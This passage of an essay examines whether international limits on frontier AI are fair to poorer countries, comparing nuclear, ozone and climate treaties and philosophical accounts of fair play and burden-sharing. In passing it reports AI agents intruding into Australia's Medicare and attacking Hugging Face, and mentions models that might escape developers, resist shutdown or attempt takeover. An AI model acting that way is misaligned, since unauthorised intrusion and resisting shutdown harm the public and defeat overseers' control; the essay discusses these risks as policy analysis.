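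All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed out of the 2017 negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. So did Japan, South Korea, Australia and every non-nuclear NATO member except the Netherlands, all of which rely on American nuclear protection. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea, are poor or lower-middle-income countries. In 1954 India had asked the superpowers to stop nuclear testing, but by 2017 it had its own arsenal to protect.

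The treaty's supporters gave up almost nothing by backing it, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and has not yet led to the removal of any warheads. Members must help people on their own territory whom nuclear tests have harmed, and a member that carried out tests must help the countries it affected. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have joined, but none of the foreign governments that tested nuclear weapons there has.

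Poorer countries could try the same approach with AI by calling for a ban on the most dangerous models, including those that American and Chinese companies already have. They would start with weaker evidence, because everyone knows what a nuclear explosion does to a city, but experts disagree about whether losing control of AI is possible. They would also have more to lose, since a better model might help a clinic in Lagos and a nuclear weapon would not. The nuclear campaign also doesn't suggest that the leading countries would comply.

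### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two scientists in the United States proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries would first freeze and then halve their use of CFCs.

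The Montreal Protocol gave countries that used less than 300 grams of CFCs per person a year, which included most of the developing world, ten more years to comply than the others. This grace period was an answer to the ladder-pulling objection, but it was not enough for China and India, the two largest latecomers. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that in 1987 developed countries had under a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. China and India used little, but by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Forecasts suggested that if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil kept expanding during the grace period, as the rules allowed, their growth could double world production from its 1986 level.

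Pfluger quotes a Chinese environmental official from before China joined the ozone treaty. The official said that if the ozone layer broke down, a fifth of the victims would be Chinese and "we'll suffer the most". But he added that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making ozone-depleting chemicals. He accepted roughly what the shared-exposure reply says about China's exposure, and still refused the limit.

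The offer to developing countries changed in London in June 1990. *Decision II/8*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), set up an interim fund to help them meet their obligations, with contributions on top of other aid. Rich and poor countries had seven seats each on its first executive committee. Britain promised at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries but the amended one met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate said they would recommend joining the protocol.

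China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010). At their June 1991 meeting, the members raised the interim fund to $200 million, according to UK Parliament (1991).

Pfluger considers the payments the main reason both countries joined, but the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and Chinese refrigerator makers wanted to export. India was harder to persuade. Two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find. Some Indians saw the treaty as "green imperialism", and officials feared depending on foreign companies for the replacement chemicals. India therefore pushed for the right to receive the technology itself as well as money.

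Some poorer countries joined without waiting for money. Mexico was the first country in the world to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Uganda, Nigeria and Kenya followed that year. They had the grace period, and most had much smaller industries to convert than China. Payments seem to have mattered most where compliance was expensive and a country's refusal could wreck the treaty, as the theory of side payments predicts.

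Pfluger also overstates the case in writing that ozone loss harms all countries equally. The World Meteorological Organization told the London meeting that ozone was falling by almost 0.5% a year over central Europe and Canada. Near the equator it had fallen only 2–3% in eleven years, about half as fast. Darker skin also gives some protection against the cancers that ultraviolet light causes. Indians therefore probably had less to fear than Norwegians, and rich countries were paying partly to protect themselves, as they had with smallpox.

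Governments were still paying into the fund more than thirty years after it began. In October 2023, they agreed to put in a record $1 billion, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that rich countries would keep paying for limits on frontier AI.

The ozone problem was easier to solve in other ways, however. Satellites could track the damage, and chemical companies could make substitutes that let a family in Delhi still have a refrigerator. The amended treaty described the money needed as "predictable", because engineers could estimate what it would cost to convert a factory. Nobody can similarly estimate what Kenya would lose if a more capable model arrived three years late. Existing models can substitute for a forbidden one in many uses, but a government would not know what else the forbidden model could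 have done.

One major contributor told the London meeting that the programme should not set a precedent for other negotiations. Pfluger doubts that it can set one unless countries can agree on feasible payments and back them with a credible threat of sanctions.

### Small islands and India on climate change

At the London meeting, the delegate from Trinidad and Tobago asked that small islands and low-lying countries have their own voice in environmental decisions. Later in 1990, island governments formed the Alliance of Small Island States. Its members together emit less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, and the highest points in Tuvalu and the Maldives are only a few metres above sea level.

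By 2009 the alliance wanted governments to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, instead of the 2°C that most large economies preferred. At that year's climate summit in Copenhagen, Tuvalu proposed a new binding agreement that would also have placed obligations on large developing countries. China and India opposed it. Tuvalu, itself very poor, was asking for limits on other poor countries because it believed their growth endangered its existence.

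India had a good argument too. It emitted less than 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, against about 16 in the United States, and rich countries had done much of their growing before anyone counted emissions. India also relied on coal to bring electricity to hundreds of millions of people, and a stricter goal would leave much less room for that. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could emit about 420 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, compared with 1,170 billion for 2°C.

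Abungu and colleagues recount that at the 2015 Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said climate justice required leaving developing countries enough room to grow. He added that rich countries should cut emissions most because they had the most room to cut. Meanwhile, the Marshall Islands helped lead a coalition of rich and poor countries that backed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

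The Paris Agreement gave both sides part of what they wanted. Governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Developed countries should lead with absolute cuts in emissions, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time. Abungu and colleagues credit much of that difference to India's forceful negotiating.

The compromise was possible partly because the agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The conflict returned at the Glasgow summit in 2021, when India, with China's support, had the final text changed so that countries would "phase down" coal power instead of phasing it out. Ministers from Fiji and the Marshall Islands protested.

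Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate projects. By their own count, they first reached that figure in 2022, and much of the money came as loans. A separate fund for countries that suffer climate damage began with pledges of about $700 million, which is very little compared with the losses.

Climate negotiators can draw on scientists' measurements of rising seas and knowledge of what causes them. Cheap solar panels have also made India's choice between growth and restraint less severe than it was in 2009. Negotiators on AI don't yet have comparable evidence of the danger or a similar way to ease that choice.

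The split could easily recur, though. Malawi would lose little from a cap on the largest training runs and could not protect itself from an engineered pandemic, so its interests might resemble Tuvalu's. India has engineers, data centres and companies that hope to build stronger models, so it might again ask for room to grow. If India and Brazil negotiated on behalf of "the Global South", they might bargain away protection that Malawi wanted.

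### How far the pattern goes

The table sets out who bore the cost of each limit and which poorer countries resisted it.

| Limit | Who bore most of the cost | Poorer countries that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | The three leading nuclear powers, which moved their tests underground | China |
| All nuclear test explosions, 1996 | Countries that had tested little or not at all | India |
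| Possession of nuclear weapons, 2017 | Nobody, since no nuclear-armed country joined | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Rich countries, for themselves and through the fund | China and India, until London |
| Warming above 1.5°C, 2015 | Shared, with each country choosing its own effort | India, over how to divide the cuts |

Poorer countries appealed to shared danger most readily against countries that were ahead of them. Nehru did so against the superpowers, the campaigners of 2017 against every nuclear-armed government, and the small islands against both rich countries and India. The countries that resisted usually had the technology or expected to have it soon. They seldom denied the danger, and the Chinese official admitted it. This suggests that better evidence of AI risk might not be enough to persuade a country such as India to accept a cap that froze its position.

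Four well-known disputes cannot establish a rule. India and China appear repeatedly, and both had bargaining power that Bolivia lacks. Governments also acted for reasons that had little to do with danger or development. Pakistan's nuclear policy, for example, followed India's.

These cases are also a poor guide to AI because, in each, most governments agreed to a limit only after people could point to harm that had already happened, such as sick fishermen or a measured hole in the ozone layer. Nehru came closest to asking for restraint in advance, since he wanted nuclear tests to stop partly because nobody knew what they would do, but the superpowers took nine years to sign even a partial ban.

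## Does shared danger make the limits fair?

India refused the 1996 test ban and China stayed out of the ozone treaty until 1991, but neither government denied the danger. India objected to the terms, and China joined once rich countries had improved them. A government could likewise accept all three premises of the shared-exposure reply and agree that a limit on frontier AI would make its people safer, but still object that the limit divides the burdens unfairly.

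Suppose ten households live below a dam that one of them built to sell electricity, and the dam begins to crack. All ten would drown if it burst, so the other nine would gain from a repair even if they paid for all of it. It would still be unfair to send them the bill. Their interest in staying alive explains why they might pay, but it doesn't show that they ought to.

### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 1955 that people who limit their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called it the principle of fair play. Simmons explains in *The Principle of Fair Play* that Rawls applied it only to schemes that are just, benefit everyone involved and need nearly everyone to cooperate. Under the principle, anyone who has accepted the benefits of such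 a scheme has a duty to do their part, even if they could get the benefits without doing so.

Fair play could give a reason to join where self-interest does not. A country with large data centres may do best by carrying on while the leaders hold back, but on Hart's view it would wrong them. Unlike Rawls, Simmons denies that a duty of fair play arises only when everyone's cooperation is necessary. He imagines a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the residents ignored the ban. A resident who waters his lawn anyway takes advantage of his neighbours. By the same reasoning, Malawi might have a duty to respect a cap on frontier training even though its signature adds almost nothing to anyone's safety.

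Only those who have restrained themselves have the right to demand restraint from others. If American companies went on training larger models while Washington denied chips to Indonesia, the United States would have given nothing up, and Indonesia would owe it no restraint under this principle.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought the principle would let people impose duties on strangers by doing them favours. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each of its 365 adults a day to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. Your turn comes after 138 days, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but you never agreed to the scheme. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up the day.

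Kenya could say the same about a pause that only the United States and China had agreed to. Simmons distinguishes between receiving a benefit and accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the victim has received a benefit without accepting it. Kenyans could not refuse protection from an AI catastrophe, so receiving it does not show that they accepted it.

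The philosopher George Klosko answers that some benefits are important enough to create a duty to contribute even for people who have not accepted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he thinks this duty exists if the benefit is worth the effort of contributing, if we can presume that anyone would want it, and if the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Neighbourhood broadcasts are too trivial to qualify. Nearly anyone would want protection from an engineered pandemic, and it is worth the burdens of the limits if the second premise of the shared-exposure reply is true. But the reply includes no argument that those burdens are fairly distributed, so on Klosko's account it cannot establish a duty to join.

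Two further objections apply to a limit that the leaders have already drafted. One critic calls fair play "a powerfully conservative principle", because it asks people to support the existing scheme when a different one might have served them better. Brazil could agree that a cap written in Washington and Beijing is better than none and still object that one with a technology fund would have been better for Brazil. Other critics accept that people who benefit owe something in return but think they may choose what to give. Ghana might reasonably offer to run laboratories that watch for new viruses. A country that hosts frontier training could not do the same, because no number of laboratories would make up for an unsafe training run.

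### Dividing the cost

Simmons suggests that people owe a share of the burdens in proportion to their share of the benefits. In the earlier game between a leader and a latecomer, joint restraint was worth $9 billion to the leader and cost it $5 billion, while it was worth $5.4 billion to the latecomer and cost it $3 billion. Dividing the total cost of $8 billion in proportion to benefit gives the same $5 billion and $3 billion, so on this rule the leader owes the latecomer nothing, even if the latecomer is much poorer.

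The philosopher Henry Shue reaches a very different result. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), asked how rich and poor states should share the costs of protecting the ozone layer and the climate. He defended three principles:

- Contribution: those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens until they have made up for it.
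- Ability to pay: when everyone has to contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
- Guaranteed minimum: when some people have far more than enough and others lack the essentials of a decent life, it is unfair not to guarantee everyone those essentials.

Shue illustrates ability to pay with three people whose yearly incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900. A flat contribution of one-third, though it sounds fair, would leave the poorest person with $600, which is too little if it costs $750 a year to survive where she lives. He concludes by the same reasoning that people who lack essentials should not bear even the cost of their own cooperation. For environmental problems, all three principles imply that the rich industrial states should pay first.

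The table applies these ideas to the game, with amounts in billions of dollars. The middle row shows the smallest payment that would persuade a self-interested latecomer to join.

| Rule | Leader bears | Latecomer bears | Payment to the latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to benefit | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Smallest payment that works | 6.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Richer country pays, as Shue argues | 8 | 0 | 3 |

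In this example, the fair payment under Shue's rule would leave the leader with an expected cost of 9, the same as if it held back alone while the latecomer carried on. It would cut the latecomer's expected cost from 2.4 to 0.6. With other figures, fairness could demand more than a self-interested leader would pay.

Shue also anticipated the shared-exposure reply. He accepted that stopping ozone loss and global warming might be in poor states' interest, but thought it unfair to expect their help while they had more urgent problems and no promise of help with them. He compared this to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and mend a leak in your roof. The comparison suits a slow danger better than a fast one. If Christiano is right that an attempted AI takeover could come as early as 2027, it might be as urgent for Malawi as for the United States. But if the danger is decades away,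 Malawi's ministers can fairly object, like the starving man, that they have more urgent problems.

International lawyers call the general idea "common but differentiated responsibilities". Stone (2004) explains that the responsibilities are common because some risks affect every nation, and he includes public health and terrorism as well as the climate. They are differentiated because rich countries should usually carry more of the burden. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period is an example.

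A grace period would be more dangerous for frontier AI than for CFCs, because one country's extra CFCs added a little to a worldwide total, whereas one badly controlled model might cause the catastrophe by itself. It would be safer to hold latecomers to the same ceiling on dangerous models and compensate them with money or access. Shue's guaranteed minimum also protects people who lack food and clean water, not investors in a Bengaluru AI company. That minimum is a good reason to compensate villages in Bihar for a delay in medical tools, but a poor reason to exempt the company from a cap.

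### The claims of people exposed to the risk

Besides asking for a fair split of the repair bill, the households below the dam could object that nobody consulted them before building it. Likewise, the people of Malawi did not choose to live with the risk that frontier AI creates, and they get little of the profit. In the shared-exposure reply, their exposure is a reason for them to accept limits, but it is also a reason for them to demand that the leaders accept some.

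Shue's contribution principle covers costs that have already fallen on people, such as damage to the ozone layer. An AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen, so the claim has to rest on the risk itself. The American legal scholar George Fletcher offered a way to do this in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Drivers all endanger each other to about the same degree, so none has a special complaint. A pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable danger to him, and Fletcher argued that he should therefore pay for the damage if he crashes, even if he was careful. Companies in California could harm people in Lilongwe, who pose no similar danger to California.

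Governments have accepted this kind of liability before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia a simple claim for the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's agents in 2026. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. For the worst cases, people can only claim prevention, or compensation in advance for living with the risk.

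Frontier developers could reply that people in poor countries benefit from their work. Shue answered the same argument about industry by saying that poor countries had mostly paid for the medicines and machines they received. His answer is weaker for AI, since a student in Nairobi can use a chatbot for free and a company in Lagos can download an open model. But most Malawians are not online, so they bear the risk without much benefit.

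Developers also can't claim they didn't know about the danger. Shue thought it was wrong to punish factory owners who could not have known what carbon dioxide does, but right to hold them responsible for the damage. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument also supports limits on latecomers. If an Indian company built a dangerous model, it would put Malawians at risk just as an American company does. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), which draws on Shue's work, rejects both rich states' denial of historical responsibility and the idea that a country may develop however it likes. Shared exposure therefore supports limits on whoever creates the danger, which today mostly means companies in the United States and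 China.

Nozick offers an argument for compensating the countries that limits would hold back. He thought people may forbid an activity that endangers them, but if it is a normal and important part of life, they must make up for the disadvantage they cause. For example, a society that forbids someone with epilepsy to drive should help with the cost of taxis. He did not extend this to unusual activities, so nobody owes compensation to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. Training a frontier model is rare, so a Brazilian company that had to stop at a cap might get nothing under this rule. But buying ordinary computing equipment and using a good model are becoming normal parts of running a business. If limits put these out of reach in Brazil, Nozick's principle would require those who gain the extra safety to pay compensation.

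### Do security arguments serve incumbents?

Some critics think the discussion of safety gives the leading companies and countries an excuse for staying ahead. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make this case about American policy. They argue that officials wanted to prevent the use of AI as a weapon but never defined what that meant, so they regulated computing power because they could count it. Computing power then became the goal. The Commerce Department's reasons for rescinding the Diffusion Framework, for example, concerned industry and diplomacy, not any change in the danger. Later in 2025 the administration approved exports of powerful Nvidia chips to some Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

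The limits also don't cover many weapons. Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap hardware. Large companies can afford the reports and secure buildings that the rules require, but small laboratories often can't. Gupta and Reddie write that this version of safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for countries in the Global South. They say it forces those countries to rent AI from companies abroad, while surveillance tools that the rules don't cover spread among them.

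Gupta and Reddie's argument is convincing about the caps on chips, which sorted countries by their relations with Washington, but less convincing about high thresholds for training. A start-up in Nairobi that adapts an open model to Swahili uses a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would not stop it. Their argument also concerns weapons. A small model can steer a drone, but nobody expects one to escape its developer and resist being shut down, so size may be a better guide to the risk of losing control than to the risk from weapons. They still accept some limits, and want governments to define the harm and test systems for the ability to cause it. That would leave most latecomers alone and could catch a dangerous small model from a rich country.

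In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), the Indian law student Shivam Kumar makes a related complaint about how Washington took the decision. Countries in the middle tier had no court or forum where they could challenge their place, and no right to an explanation. He asks at least for public criteria that affected states help write, and a way to appeal. He concedes that fair criteria would still sort countries into groups, and that states with more advanced technology would have more influence over the criteria, but he argues that some shared control is better than none. During the Cold War, Western governments controlled exports through a closed committee called CoCom. Its 1996 successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is still far from equal, but it included more countries and published its lists.

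### Does the safety agenda ignore present harms?

Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher who helps to draft her country's AI policy, thinks international work on AI safety focuses on the wrong things. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system on real people. For example, an automated welfare system can stop someone's payments with no way to appeal, even if its model has passed every test for dangerous abilities.

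Orembo's most alarming example comes from the UN scientific panel, whose preliminary report in July 2026 described machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Developers rarely test for such mistakes in languages with few online texts. She adds that safety rules are often written for countries with working courts and regulators. A company's published report on its model does little good where no regulator has the power to act on it.

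A cap on frontier training would not correct mistranslated prescriptions. If an African government has only two officials who understand AI, sending both to negotiate a cap leaves nobody to check the translations. This is close to Shue's complaint about the leaking roof, since the leaders in AI would be asking for help with their most urgent problem while ignoring other people's.

But Orembo calls the dangers of frontier models "legitimate concerns", and her remedy would help with both problems. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. Its staff could test medical translation in Hausa and check whether a foreign model would help someone make a virus. The leaders could pay for it as part of an agreement on frontier limits, which would give African governments something they need in return for their attention.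 If a leader refused to pay, critics would have good reason to doubt its concern for Africans.

### Who measures the risk?

Much of the evidence about frontier risk comes from the companies that build the models. They run many of the tests and decide how much to publish, and some would profit if limits kept rivals out. Government safety institutes don't remove the problem because, as Orembo points out, they see unreleased models only through voluntary arrangements with the companies. At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold the infrastructure, they also hold the evidence about its risks.

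The obvious reply is to rely on independent assessments, such as the *International AI Safety Report* and those of the UN panel. Companies don't choose who writes them. More than 30 governments and international bodies nominate advisers to the report, though Britain started it and a British government institute provides its secretariat. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections and allowed no more than two from any one country, so the panel is harder to dismiss as a Western project, although Bengio helps lead both the panel and the report.

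Both groups' evidence is much less independent than their membership. They mostly review what others have found, which for unreleased models usually means what a company chose to disclose. An honest panel with members from every region can still reach the wrong answer if companies withhold the relevant test results. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei proposed, would help if the company could not choose them or remove them after a bad report.

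Some evidence does not depend on the companies' goodwill. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and Australian officials kept their own records of the intrusion into Medicare. The superforecasters, who had no AI company to protect, estimated that the risk of extinction was low but not zero.

How much to discount a company's warning should also depend on what the company asks for. If Anthropic cites the danger as a reason to deny chips to Chinese rivals, it is arguing for a policy that serves its commercial interest. If it cites the danger as a reason to let inspectors into its own offices, it bears some of the burden, and the warning deserves more trust. This test is imperfect, since a rich company might accept inspections that would ruin a smaller competitor.

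### Limits that end and limits that last

Latecomers might tolerate an unequal rule for five years that they would reject as permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an agreement to cap training compute should end. He reviewed eight sets of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions that would show the danger had passed and end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

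He recommends a five-year term, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

The conditions are hard to write, and Finke considers several. Governments could wait for experts to agree that researchers know how to control advanced AI, but those experts may weigh the dangers differently from the governments. They could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. They could wait until a single international project had taken over frontier development, but if the project needed a particular country, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing to join. Finke also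 notes that some people might spend money to preserve the agreement even after safe development became possible. A company whose old models still dominated the market would have a reason to do so.

If governments set a cap at the level the leaders have already reached, it could help latecomers catch up. Suppose a latecomer's largest training run uses a hundredth of the permitted compute and grows fivefold each year. The latecomer would reach the cap in less than three years. If the cap lasted five years, the latecomer could train models as large as the leaders' for the rest of that time, though the leaders would still have more data, customers and experience. If the cap were lower and the leaders kept their existing larger models, the gap in compute would last as long as the cap.

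A limit with a fixed term can still become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and kept the distinction between the five nuclear powers and everyone else. In return, countries without nuclear weapons received promises, including one to finish a test ban by 1996, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Unequal limits can also fail once a restricted country is strong enough to reject them. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan large warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

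Finke's own proposal gives latecomers little control over the ending. He assumes that the signatories are NATO's members and China, who would press other states to join. He recommends that a signatory be able to withdraw after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data centre took to build. This would let signatories stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building one. The scenario is reasonable from the point of view of safety, but it treats a latecomer catching up as a reason for the leaders to resume. Powerful countries also find it easier to leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice left the Paris Agreement, while many governments still refuse to recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (North Korea was also building bombs, so the cases differ in more than power.)

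Automatic expiry is dangerous because the limit might lapse while the models were still unsafe. One solution would be to end the leaders' privileges on a fixed date, even if the cap continued. After five years, for example, they might have to withdraw any model above the cap or share the tools and data they had used to make it safe.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for telling a protective limit from a ladder-pulling one:

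- It binds the leaders first, because they create most of the danger and have gained most from it.
- What triggers it is the risk that a model or activity poses, whatever the nationality of the people involved.
- It can end, under conditions that governments have agreed in advance.
- The countries it binds have a say in it and a share of the benefits.

*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes four different tests of fairness in AI: who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain skills and capacity. These overlap with the last of the tests above. They were written for sharing the AI economy more widely, so they don't cover whether a limit binds the leaders or can end. Effoduh and colleagues argue that the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights makes helping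 poorer countries a legal duty. The United States signed that covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the duty would not bind the country with the most frontier companies.

| Limit | Binds leaders first | Follows risk, not nationality | Can end | Voice and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by the leaders | Yes | Yes, if every frontier developer is included | Yes, when the leaders choose | The leaders decide; others are not bound |
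| Universal cap | Only if they can't keep stronger models | Mostly | If the agreement says how | Depends on who writes it |
| Licensing | Only if existing models need licences | If the criteria are public and technical | Yes, for anyone who meets the conditions | Depends on who issues the licences |
| Denial of chips | No | No | When the denying country chooses | No |

A pause by the leaders is the fairest of the limits. Its main fault is that other countries have no say in when it ends, although their safety depends on the timing. They also wait longer for new products. Because they give up no freedom of their own, they are mainly owed a warning before development resumes and continued access to existing models.

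Whether a universal cap is fair depends on its details. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would pass the first test only if companies had to withdraw anything larger. It would pass the second only roughly, because compute is an imperfect sign of danger. A limit on dangerous abilities would track the risk better, but it would be harder to inspect, and the companies with the best laboratories would have the most influence over the tests. Poorer countries could get a real voice if they held half the seats on the body that sets the cap, as they did on the ozone fund's first executive committee. Their share of the benefits might include computing time or guaranteed access to the best permitted models.

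Licensing can be the fairest arrangement or nearly the least fair, depending on its terms. It would meet all four tests of fairness if an international body licensed anyone who passed a published safety test, helped poorer applicants pay for it, and required existing frontier models to pass too. If Washington could refuse a licence without giving reasons, licensing would meet none of the four, except that some applicants would eventually get a licence.

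Chip denial fails all four tests, and the November 2026 rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters, fails the second by design. The rule's defenders can argue that nationality is a reasonable guide to risk, because an authoritarian government can order a company to hand over its models. If so, officials could turn the denial into a form of licensing that requires companies, including American ones, to be free from such orders, secure against theft, and open to outside inspectors. A Chinese company would probably still fail, at least for now, but a Malaysian one would know what it had to do to pass.
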